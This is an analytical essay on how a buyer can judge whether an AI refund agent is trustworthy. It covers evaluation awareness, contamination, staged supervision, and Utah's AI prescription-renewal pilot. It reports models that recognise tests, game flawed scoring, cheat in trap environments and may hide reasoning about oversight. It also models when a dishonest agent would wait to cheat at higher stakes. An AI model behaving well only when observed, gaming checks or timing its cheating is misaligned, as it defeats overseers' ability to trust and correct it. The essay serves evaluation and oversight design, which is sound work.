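To measure faking, psychologists typically ask some volunteers to answer a test honestly and others to answer as if they badly wanted the job. A 1999 review by Viswesvaran and Ones found that people told to fake raised their scores on personality scales by roughly half a standard deviation, and by more in some studies. Overt integrity tests, which ask directly about theft, are easier to fake. A 2000 review by George Alliger and Stephen Dwight found a gain of about one standard deviation on these tests, enough to lift a candidate from the 16th percentile to the 50th. The gain on personality-based integrity tests was a little over half as large. Coaching raised scores on overt tests further but gave no clear added advantage on personality-based ones.

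Real applicants seem to distort their answers less than these experiments show is possible. In a 2006 review, Scott Birkeland and colleagues found that applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness than people who had nothing to gain from a good score, but only about 0.1 higher on extraversion. In 2007, Joyce Hogan, Paul Barrett and Robert Hogan reported on 5,266 rejected job applicants who took the same personality test again six months later. They had good reason to improve their answers, yet no more than about 5% did so on any one scale. However, they may already have exaggerated the first time.

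Psychologists disagree about whether faking makes personality tests worse at predicting performance. Ones, Viswesvaran and Angelika Reiss argued in 1996 that it doesn't, because adjusting scores for a tendency to give socially desirable answers left their validity unchanged. Critics doubt that the scales used for the adjustment detect faking at all. The ranking stays the same if every applicant exaggerates by the same amount, but if a few exaggerate a great deal, they move to the top, where employers hire. In a 2003 experiment by Rose Mueller-Hanson and colleagues, people with an incentive to fake got higher scores that predicted their performance less well, and the errors were worst among high scorers.

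Studies that tested real applicants and followed them into the job offer employers some reassurance, because their validity figures already include the effect of any faking. But the figures apply only while applicants keep faking in the same way, and a new coaching book can change how they fake.

### Models that have seen the questions

Language models describe themselves flatteringly on personality questionnaires even without coaching. In a 2024 study, Aadesh Salecha and colleagues varied how many items of a questionnaire a model saw at once. When models saw more items, which made the questionnaire easier to recognise, their answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each scale. The scores of GPT-4, which is now several generations old, shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations. Since such answers predict little about an agent's conduct, the retailer can ignore them.

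A more serious problem for benchmarks is *data contamination*, which *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines as exposure to the test items during training. A contaminated model may reproduce a memorised answer and look better than it is. Outsiders depend on the developer to tell them whether a model was trained on the test items. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 (a system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model) at first stated that the company had trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. Anthropic corrected this to say that it had also trained on the public test puzzles, and replaced a chart of scores on the public test with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

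Training towards a test can be legitimate. Medical students who study for an exam learn some medicine, and a developer that trains an agent on thousands of honesty tickets may make it more honest. But the agent may instead learn to report truthfully only when a ticket looks like those in the training set. Both agents would score the same on familiar tickets, so the retailer needs tickets that offer the same temptation in an unfamiliar form.

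### Models that can tell a test from real work

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking 12 models to distinguish 413 records of conversations and tasks that came from tests from 333 that came from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

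These scores depended partly on which model wrote the record and how the question was worded. Every model rated records written by Claude models as more natural than others, and authorship accounted for about 11% of the variance in ratings of real-use records. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit on what models detect unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified.

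Models can become more aware that they are being tested without anyone training them to. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that this awareness had risen during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes that part of the training, which was meant to improve capabilities, came before any safety training, and included no alignment tests. Even so, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply learned to mention alignment tests everywhere.

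Later models show more evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it suspected a test significantly more often than its earlier models did. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

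Counting only the times a model writes that it may be in a test misses many of the times it recognises one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models whose internal activity could be read. In all six, a simple statistical method applied to that activity separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did (correlations stayed below 0.19). A retailer that searches its agent's written reasoning for the word "test" and finds nothing therefore learns little about whether the agent recognised one.

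### What recognition does to conduct

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six OpenAI models all responded worse to warnings in a safety test than in similar situations in real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model behaves better when it knows someone is testing it.

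A likely explanation is that models guessed wrong about the purpose of the test. Models that correctly inferred it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their materials succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved their results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only roughly matched the real cases, so the size of the gaps is less certain than their direction.

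Claude Fable 5.2 seems to fit the usual worry better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put it in a test environment with a tempting shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with one added line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The added line revealed roughly what the test measured, so this result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. peralice's result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

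Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across a set of purpose-built traps, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. A further check by peralice is more worrying for a buyer, because Fable 5.2 exploited an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to be flawed, and peralice's impression was that it exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes a ranking by the testing company Gray Swan in which both models also do well. Rates of exploiting gaps in the scoring ran from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A buyer should be wary of a model at 62.8%, but the 0.8% could reflect either good conduct or skill at spotting traps.

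Telling models that they may be monitored changes some models' behaviour much more than others'. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports an experiment in which ten models, most of them older, chose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, and the increase ranged from about 5 to 50 points depending on the model. The increase also depended on which value the rule conflicted with, but the rule was worded differently for each value, which may explain part of that variation.

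Other work found little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted or removed statements of test awareness in the reasoning of open models, and the answers hardly changed. It also cites evidence that models may act more safely because of what they learned about tests in training, even when they never mention a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it are only weakly linked. A high detection score is therefore a reason to check whether an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, but doesn't by itself show that it does.

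### When a pass carries no information

Suppose the retailer wants to distinguish a trustworthy agent from one that behaves only when observed. The figures in this table are invented.

| Agent | Passes the test | Honest throughout the same temptations when unobserved |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 95% | 95% |
| Behaves only when observed | 95% | 1% |

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a result should change the retailer's mind:

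likelihood ratio = chance of the result if trustworthy ÷ chance of the result if not

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

For a pass, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1. If the retailer put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of the trustworthy agent before the test, a pass leaves them at 4 to 1. A harder test doesn't help if both agents pass it equally often. An honest record from unobserved work would have a ratio of 95 and raise the odds to 380 to 1, but someone would have to see that record without the agent recognising the check.

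The test still removes agents that cheat even when observed. Suppose that of 100 candidates, 60 are trustworthy, 30 cheat whether observed or not, and 10 cheat only when unobserved. If the test removes exactly those 30, the trustworthy share rises from 60% to 86%. The share that cheats only when unobserved also rises, from 10% to 14%, and all the remaining risk comes from these agents.

One of OpenAI's tests gave o3 a reason to falsify a log. Late in capabilities training, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of runs and reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen in 54.9%. By release, the figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. These results fit both of the explanations that Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its reasoning about grading and oversight.

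The ratio is exactly 1 only if the agent recognises every test. An agent that fails to recognise one test ticket in 20, and files a false report on 40% of those, fails 2% of the tickets. Its chance of passing all 250 is about 0.6%, so a clean result is more than 150 times as likely from a perfectly honest agent. This assumes that the agent's lapses in recognition are independent. If every ticket contains the same sign that it is a test, such as a courier that doesn't exist, the agent will recognise either all of them or none. With a 5% chance that it recognises none, the ratio falls to about 1.05, however many tickets the retailer writes. The retailer therefore learns more by varying the setting of the tickets than by adding new ones in the same setting.

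Imperfect recognition also makes selective cheating harder. The best detection score in EvalDetectBench is 0.89. If an agent with that score had suspicions about tests and real tickets that followed bell curves of equal width, it would have to treat about 72% of real tickets as tests, and behave well on them, to miss only one test in 100. It could still cheat on more than a quarter of real tickets, and the models in that benchmark are no longer the newest.

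### Fresh tickets and surprise checks

Held-out items, which the tester writes and keeps private, are the standard defence against contamination. Their effect depends on how much has leaked. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-search questions, in unintended ways. Anthropic flagged 11 such cases in one configuration, blocked the leaks and ran the questions again. The model still got eight right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The corrected score accounts only for the leaks Anthropic found. Private items also don't prevent evaluation awareness, because a new ticket can look just as artificial as an old one.

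Retailers use mystery shoppers to check on their staff without warning. Undercover inspectors try to carry dummy weapons through airport security, and ABC News reported in 2015 that they had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts at American airports. Some X-ray machines insert fake weapons into images of real luggage, so screeners are tested during their normal work. Surprise alone may achieve less than expected. In a randomised trial of Danish hospitals, published in 2017, inspectors found no more breaches on unannounced accreditation visits than on announced ones.

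For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a test ticket placed among real orders in the live queue. The real surroundings remove some signs that the ticket is a test, but their effect on evaluation awareness has not yet been measured. The retailer could also tell the agent that some tickets are tests. This might improve the agent's conduct, just as staff may take more care when they know about mystery shoppers, but the retailer would then learn how the agent behaves when it knows it might be observed, and less about its integrity.

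### Tests built from real records

Another remedy is to build the test from real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes having a new model continue real conversations from which identifying details have been removed. When the model uses a tool, a second model simulates the tool's response from a snapshot of the files and the original tool records. The simulation is the weak point, because an inconsistent response can reveal that the setting is artificial. OpenAI warns that a setting that fools one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

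Regenerating part of a record doesn't hide its origins either. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had models replace up to the last nine messages of real conversations with messages of their own. Some model families' records still looked more natural than others'.

The retailer can use last year's tickets with a frozen copy of its order database, so that most lookups return real data and few need simulating. It should then compare the results with live conduct, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI reports that models that did better in that safety test also tended to do better in real use, though all of them looked worse in the test than they were. Most agent benchmarks lack this kind of predictive evidence. It suggests that a test can give the wrong rate and still help a buyer choose between agents, although six models from one company are too few to estimate how well.

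### Evidence from inside the model

Developers can go further by altering a model's internal activity while it works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This shows that the method can work when researchers have trained the difference into the model themselves, but a difference that arises naturally may be harder to find.

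Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes its finding that suppressing one internal signal of test awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, to a level above Claude Opus 4.5's but below Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The increase was mainly in cooperation with harmful requests. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the same system card, Anthropic saw two possible reasons. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case suppressing the signal disabled a safeguard that would have worked with real users too. In a later experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, according to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression again increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, which is closer to what the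 retailer cares about.

Anthropic has since reported that internal evidence linked test awareness to a specific choice by the model in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no indication of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. A retailer can't look inside the models it buys, but it can ask each developer for the rate of false reports with the awareness signal intact, with it suppressed, and with an unrelated signal suppressed instead.

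## Supervised trials and permission granted in stages

The retailer can also judge the agent by the refunds it drafts for real customers. A clerk already checks every draft, and the retailer could relax those checks one step at a time while watching the results. Teaching hospitals have long supervised trainee doctors this way, and in 2026 Utah began trying it with an AI agent that renews prescriptions. An agent has less reason to suspect a test when the cases are real. But the record covers only work that somebody checked, and an agent that behaves well only when observed would build the same record as an honest one.

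### One activity at a time

Medical schools often grade trainees on separate competencies, such as communication or medical knowledge. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed judging whole pieces of work instead, which he called *entrustable professional activities*. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* (Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues, 2017) describes these as units of clinical work that a qualified person can carry out independently and that others can observe and measure. Supervisors decide about each activity separately, so a trainee may take patients' histories alone and still need someone in the room for a lumbar puncture.

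For each activity, the trainee moves through five *supervision levels*. The right-hand column applies them to the retailer.

| Level | The trainee | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches but does not do the task | Reads tickets while clerks handle them |
| 2 | Does the task with a supervisor present | Drafts refunds; a clerk approves each one before payment |
| 3 | Does the task with a supervisor on call | Pays refunds, asks about doubtful ones, and a clerk reviews the payments later |
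| 4 | Does the task unsupervised | Pays refunds, with occasional audits |
| 5 | Supervises more junior trainees | Checks the drafts of other agents |

The Knight Institute's five levels of autonomy describe how an agent involves its user. A supervision level is narrower because it applies to one agent doing one activity, so the retailer can decide separately for each activity whether its agent can work alone. It could put the agent at level 4 for parcels the courier confirms as lost, level 2 for damage claims that depend on photographs, and level 1 for complaints about injuries.

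Kleijer, Pool and colleagues (2026), in *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace*, distinguish two kinds of decision. A supervisor makes an *ad hoc* decision on the spot, such as letting a trainee take over with one patient, and can decide differently the next day. A *summative* decision formally qualifies the trainee for one activity at a stated level of autonomy. Because more depends on a summative decision, Kleijer and colleagues recommend that a team make it, using direct observation, monitoring over time, structured conversations with the trainee and the results of the care provided.

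The clerk's approval of a draft is an ad hoc decision, while a change to the agent's payment limit is a summative one, which requires a longer chain of reasoning. Kleijer and colleagues use a four-step framework by the psychologist Michael Kane. For refunds, the retailer would consider whether the clerk judged a draft correctly (*scoring*), whether the agent would do as well on similar drafts (*generalisation*), whether it would do as well without the clerk (*extrapolation*), and whether the retailer should therefore remove the clerk (*implication*). A high approval rate is evidence mainly for generalisation, and only if the clerk's judgements are sound.

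Supervisors also relax their checks for reasons unrelated to trust. Holzhausen and colleagues use a model by Roger Mayer and colleagues, which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions and distinguishes it from taking the risk. A supervisor may give an inexperienced trainee an urgent task because nobody else is around. A retailer with a long queue may likewise give an agent extra permissions, and a year later its staff may assume that the agent earned them.

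Even real trust can have a weak basis. Holzhausen and colleagues report ten Cate's distinction between trust based on credentials alone, trust based on a first impression, and *grounded* trust, which comes from intensive contact. For the retailer, the corresponding evidence would be a vendor's certificate, a good week of demonstrations, and several months of drafts that a clerk had read.

### What supervisors look for

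Kleijer and colleagues, who include ten Cate, list five qualities that influence these decisions: *capability* (knowledge and skill), *integrity* (which includes truthfulness and good intentions towards the patient), *reliability* (conscientious and consistent work), *humility* (recognising one's limits and being willing to ask for help) and *agency* (taking the initiative). Humility and agency can conflict, because a trainee must ask for help often enough to be safe but not so often that the supervisor saves no time.

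Asking for help becomes more important as supervision decreases. A supervisor in the room can catch mistakes the trainee doesn't notice, but one on call hears only about the cases the trainee raises, so patients depend on the trainee to notice when something is wrong.

Suppose two refund agents would each get 5% of tickets wrong if they never asked for help. The first asks for help on four-fifths of those tickets and the second on one-fifth. If the clerk answers every question correctly, the first agent gets 1% of tickets wrong and the second 4%. Their drafts under full supervision might look equally good. DelegationBench gives some reason to worry about whether AI agents ask for help when they need it, because every model it tested asked less often while doing a task than while judging one.

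Teachers themselves may rank the qualities differently. Duijn, Welink and colleagues (2018), in *When to trust our learners?*, asked eight medical and nine veterinary teachers in Utrecht what they would need to know before letting a learner work without direct supervision. The examples were a lumbar puncture and a caesarean section on a cow. Each teacher gave five points to the most important item, four to the next, and so on down to one. The two groups named 21 different items, including these:

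| What the teachers wanted to know | Medical group | Veterinary group |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the learner knows when the task is called for | 31 | 5 |
| Whether the learner is consistent and predictable | 22 | 9 |
| How the learner does the task, from personal observation | 19 | 9 |
| What the learner knows about the task in theory | Unranked | 22 |
| What patients, nurses, peers and others think | Unranked | 19 |
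| How often the learner has done it, how closely supervised and with what results | 9 | 15 |
| Whether the learner will ask for supervision in time | Unranked | 4 |

Asking in time received only four points, and the two items that the researchers classed as integrity received three and one. The teachers more likely took honesty for granted than cared little about it. They were judging people whom a medical or veterinary school had already admitted, so they may have concentrated on what still varied. A retailer can't take honesty for granted in an agent. The study covers only 17 teachers at one university, and it recorded what they said they needed, which may differ from what influences them on a busy ward.

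### How far supervisors disagree

When several supervisors rate trainees at work, much of the variation in scores comes from the raters. Kleijer and colleagues report that raters often account for more of the variation than trainees do. Training the raters reduces their effect on scores somewhat but doesn't remove it.

Some of this disagreement is useful. One experienced doctor may notice that a trainee frightened the patient while another notices a poor choice of needle, and both may be right. Kleijer and colleagues call this *legitimate subjectivity* and distinguish it from *bias*, which comes from information irrelevant to the work. Bias may concern a group, as when a rater marks women down, or an individual. Kleijer and colleagues cite an experiment by Tweed and colleagues in which examiners who had several credible sources of evidence about a trainee still changed their scores after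 hearing an anecdote. A clerk who hears that the agent once paid a fraudster may judge its next drafts more harshly.

If one clerk approves 95% of an agent's drafts and another approves 85%, the retailer can't tell whether the gap comes from the clerks or from the tickets they were given. This is easier to check with agents than with trainees. A trainee performs a given lumbar puncture only once, but the retailer can send the same 200 drafts to both clerks without telling either that the other has seen them. The retailer then knows how much of the gap comes from the clerks, and it can ask them about the drafts on which they disagree. The clerks' rate of agreement is also a benchmark for the agent, which can't be expected to agree with them much more than they agree with each other.

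### Utah's prescription renewals

Doctronic, a telehealth company, is piloting an agent in Utah that renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the pilot the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

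A patient proves their identity and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. The agent compares the photo with prescription records held by Surescripts and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It then either sends a pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances. In ten Cate's terms, this is one activity with tight boundaries.

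The agreement reduces supervision in three phases. In October 2026 Utah approved a similar scheme for Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026).

| Physician review | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
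| Every case, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A sample, every month | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

Published accounts disagree about whether the threshold of 250 applies to each class of medication or overall. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which is based on a Politico report, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* both give it as 250 prescriptions in each class. But the agreement twice specifies the first 250 patients and makes no separate count for each class, so the threshold is 250 patients overall. The drug list has at least nine classes, so a separate threshold for each would require more than 2,000 reviews before the agent could renew every kind of drug alone.

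The agreement also names measures for the first phase, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no thresholds the agent must meet. It defines the phases only by number of patients, although the state can demand further safeguards or end the agreement at any time. Utah seems to have become more careful since then. HealthDay reports that two other new pilots need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, and that a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee Nolla's reviews.

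The second phase may also have changed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. The state can amend the plan in writing, so each account could be correct for a different date. If the 10% figure is right, the agent would go directly from complete review to sampling.

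### Whether physicians agreed in 91% or 97% of cases

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

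A second physician then reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of recommended renewals, either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate. This figure is higher than the 91% rate of agreement with the first physician because the second review gave the agent, in effect, another chance.

The 91% figure is the better one to compare with other agents, because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had disputed, which could only raise the agent's score. If the second physician had also reviewed the approved cases and objected to some, the share that satisfied both would have been lower than 91%. Still, the second physician sided with the agent in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, which suggests that many of the disputes reflected differences between physicians.

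The agent's decisions to escalate also matter, because they are its way of asking for help. Physicians agreed with 69% of them and found the other 31% overcautious. For every 100 requests, the results look like this:

| Requests | The agent | The first physician |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | Recommended renewal | Agreed |
| 6 | Recommended renewal | Wanted more information |
| 19 | Escalated | Agreed |
| 9 | Escalated | Found this overcautious |

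The agent and the physician agreed on about 85 of the 100 cases. If "overcautious" means that the physician would have renewed, an agent that renewed everything would have matched the physician on about 75. The agent's skill lies in that ten-point difference and in which cases it picked out. TechTarget quotes the state's office as considering overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, and the office is in no hurry to reduce it.

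Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the decisions. They may have been fair, but their employer gains from a good result, and in research on integrity tests, studies by the tests' publishers reported higher validity than studies by others. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after launch, so under the agreement the figures should come from at most 250 patients.

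### What 250 patients can show

Even if all 250 patients made one request each, the agent would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval around the 91% would run from about 86% to 94%. That is precise enough to show that the agent usually agrees with Doctronic's physicians on routine renewals. The trial can also reveal frequent faults, because a mistake that affects one renewal in 20 is practically certain to occur at least once in 250.

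In 250 renewals, a fault that affects one in 1,000 has only about a 22% chance of appearing at all. Even if none of the 250 were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be about 1.2%. The cases are also spread over many drugs. If each patient renewed one of 190 drugs at random, about a quarter of the drugs would never appear. That share would be smaller if some patients renewed several drugs, but larger because real demand is concentrated on a few popular ones.

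For example, flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, remained on the list after clinical experts working with the state had removed several riskier drugs. In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing it, after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had publicly raised concerns about drugs of this type. People found this risk by reading the list critically. A trial of 250 patients could easily have missed it, because the trial might have included one person taking flecainide, or none.

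The same memorandum proposed extra conditions for other drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the agent would have to ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs, and pass the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file and a visit with a physician at around 90 days. In effect, Utah was dividing "renewing prescriptions" into smaller activities and setting the supervision for each according to the drug's risk, before the agent had much of a record on any of them.

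Reviewers could also miss what the agent missed, because they judged each renewal on the information it had gathered. According to the memorandum, a pharmacy record may lack recent laboratory values, blood pressure readings and diagnoses that the patient doesn't mention. Physicians asked for more information in 9% of recommended renewals, but they can do so only if they notice that something is missing. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records but not require it, partly because many adults have no regular doctor.

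Agreement with a physician is also only a proxy for what happens to the patient. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic itself analysed the cases in which its agent and the physicians disagreed, and rated them minor-to-moderate risk at most. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Early users may also differ from later ones, and the office says it doesn't know how.

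In later phases, the agent will handle more cases and physicians will review a smaller share of them. Suppose it handles 10,000 renewals a month and ten of them are dangerous. A random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample about 65%. By the time a physician finds a dangerous renewal, the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks.

### A trainee that doesn't learn from correction

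*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) discusses a limit to the comparison with trainee doctors. Trust in a trainee grows partly because the trainee learns from supervision and is morally accountable for the outcome. An AI system doesn't learn from a supervisor's correction and isn't morally accountable, and it may get worse without warning when its developer updates the model. The paper concludes that someone has to keep verifying the system's behaviour over time.

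Developers can use corrections to change the system, but results from the old version may not apply to the new one. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the agent to approve more renewals, given how many escalations physicians had found overcautious. The tuned agent would be a new candidate. It would approve some cases that the old agent had sent to a physician, and the 91% would not apply to those cases. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello of Stanford, who is concerned that vendors can make large changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

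### The pilot in late 2026

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and urged the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in the first phase. That is a good defence of the first phase, but it doesn't justify moving to the second. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose that move to autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

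Independent evidence was slow to arrive. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. By the time of Fierce Healthcare's report, the state had begun an independent review and formed a working group with the licensing board. In October, it announced outside evaluators along with new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The published agreement rates still come from Doctronic's physicians.

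The pilot was still running in the autumn. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed it among the state's AI pilots in October, and HealthDay reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from its list. The original term was 12 months from signing, with one possible extension of up to another 12. In the latest account of the pilot's phase, from about seven months after launch, physicians were still approving every renewal. Utah's experience so far therefore provides evidence about a closely supervised agent, but little about how the agent would perform alone.

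### How users extend trust without a formal trial

Most people who use agents make no formal decision of this kind. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied how people use Claude Code, a programming tool that asks for approval by default. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

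A change in how people supervise would explain both trends. Users who are asked to approve each command can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, while users who have switched off the prompts have to watch and step in. In ten Cate's terms, many users seem to be moving from level 2 towards level 3. Even experienced users, though, still use full automatic approval in fewer than half of their sessions.

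Experience may not be what causes the change. People who have good results may keep using the tool while disappointed users leave, and experienced users may choose different tasks. The figures also don't show whether the trust was deserved. A user who interrupts in 9% of turns may be catching most of the serious mistakes or only the obvious ones. The study is useful to the retailer mainly as a warning that permissions grow through habit. The retailer should record each increase as a decision, with a date, a reason and the version of the agent.

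### When the next job is different

A good record can also mislead because the next job may require different skills. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue studied sales workers at 131 firms. Workers who sold twice as much were about 14% more likely to become managers, relative to the usual rate of promotion. But among those who became managers, the ones who had sold twice as much contributed about 7.5% less to their team's sales.

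This doesn't mean that selling well makes someone a bad manager. Weak sellers needed other strengths to be promoted, while top sellers could be promoted on sales alone. The same effect made school grades and test scores look negatively correlated among the medical students in the simulation by Zimmermann and colleagues. If the firms only wanted good managers, they gave too much weight to sales. But they may also have wanted the prospect of promotion to encourage everyone to sell more. A retailer has less reason to accept this trade-off, because it can't count on an agent working harder in the hope of a larger payment limit.

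The firms gave sales less weight when the manager's job carried more responsibility, which suggests they knew of the problem. Letting the refund agent handle refunds of $40 instead of $20 is a small change to the same activity, but moving it from refunds to negotiating with suppliers is like promoting a salesperson to manager. So is moving it to level 5, since an agent that drafts good refunds may still be poor at noticing bad ones.

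### When the stakes are higher

An agent that has behaved well may cheat once it has more to gain, even in the same job. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) presents a mathematical model of two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. Some partners want lasting cooperation and others would rather cheat, and both the benefits of cooperation and the gains from cheating grow with the stakes. Starting small limits what an honest partner can lose while learning which kind of partner the other is.

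How fast the stakes rise affects when a cheat acts. In a much simplified version, let *s* be what an agent could gain by cheating now, *s*′ what it could gain at the next stage, and *q* the chance that it will still be in the job by then. An agent that cares only about this gain will wait if:

*q* × *s*′ > *s*

Suppose the retailer raises the refund limit from $50 to $500 in one step. A dishonest agent would wait if it had more than a 10% chance of keeping the job, so the retailer would learn nothing from its spotless record at $50. If the limit rises by a fifth, to $60, the agent would wait only if that chance were above 83%. Smaller steps therefore make a dishonest agent more likely to act early, when it can do less damage. They are also slow, since reaching $500 by increases of a fifth takes 13 steps.

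It is uncertain whether AI agents plan ahead in this way. The overstepping in AuthorizationBench looked more like a response to ordinary pressure than a long-term strategy. But an agent without a strategy can still fail at higher stakes, because it may face larger temptations, angrier customers and cleverer fraudsters than it did when handling $20 refunds. Its record contains no evidence of how it would handle them.

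### Steps small enough to limit the loss

The retailer can reply that it doesn't need to know which kind of agent it has, as long as each step limits how much it can lose. Suppose it lets the agent pay up to 400 refunds a week without approval, each of up to $30, and a clerk reviews the payments every Friday. If every payment were wrong, the retailer would lose at most $12,000 by Friday, regardless of the agent's integrity, the quality of the tests or how anyone interprets its record. With a limit of $500 per refund, it could lose $200,000.

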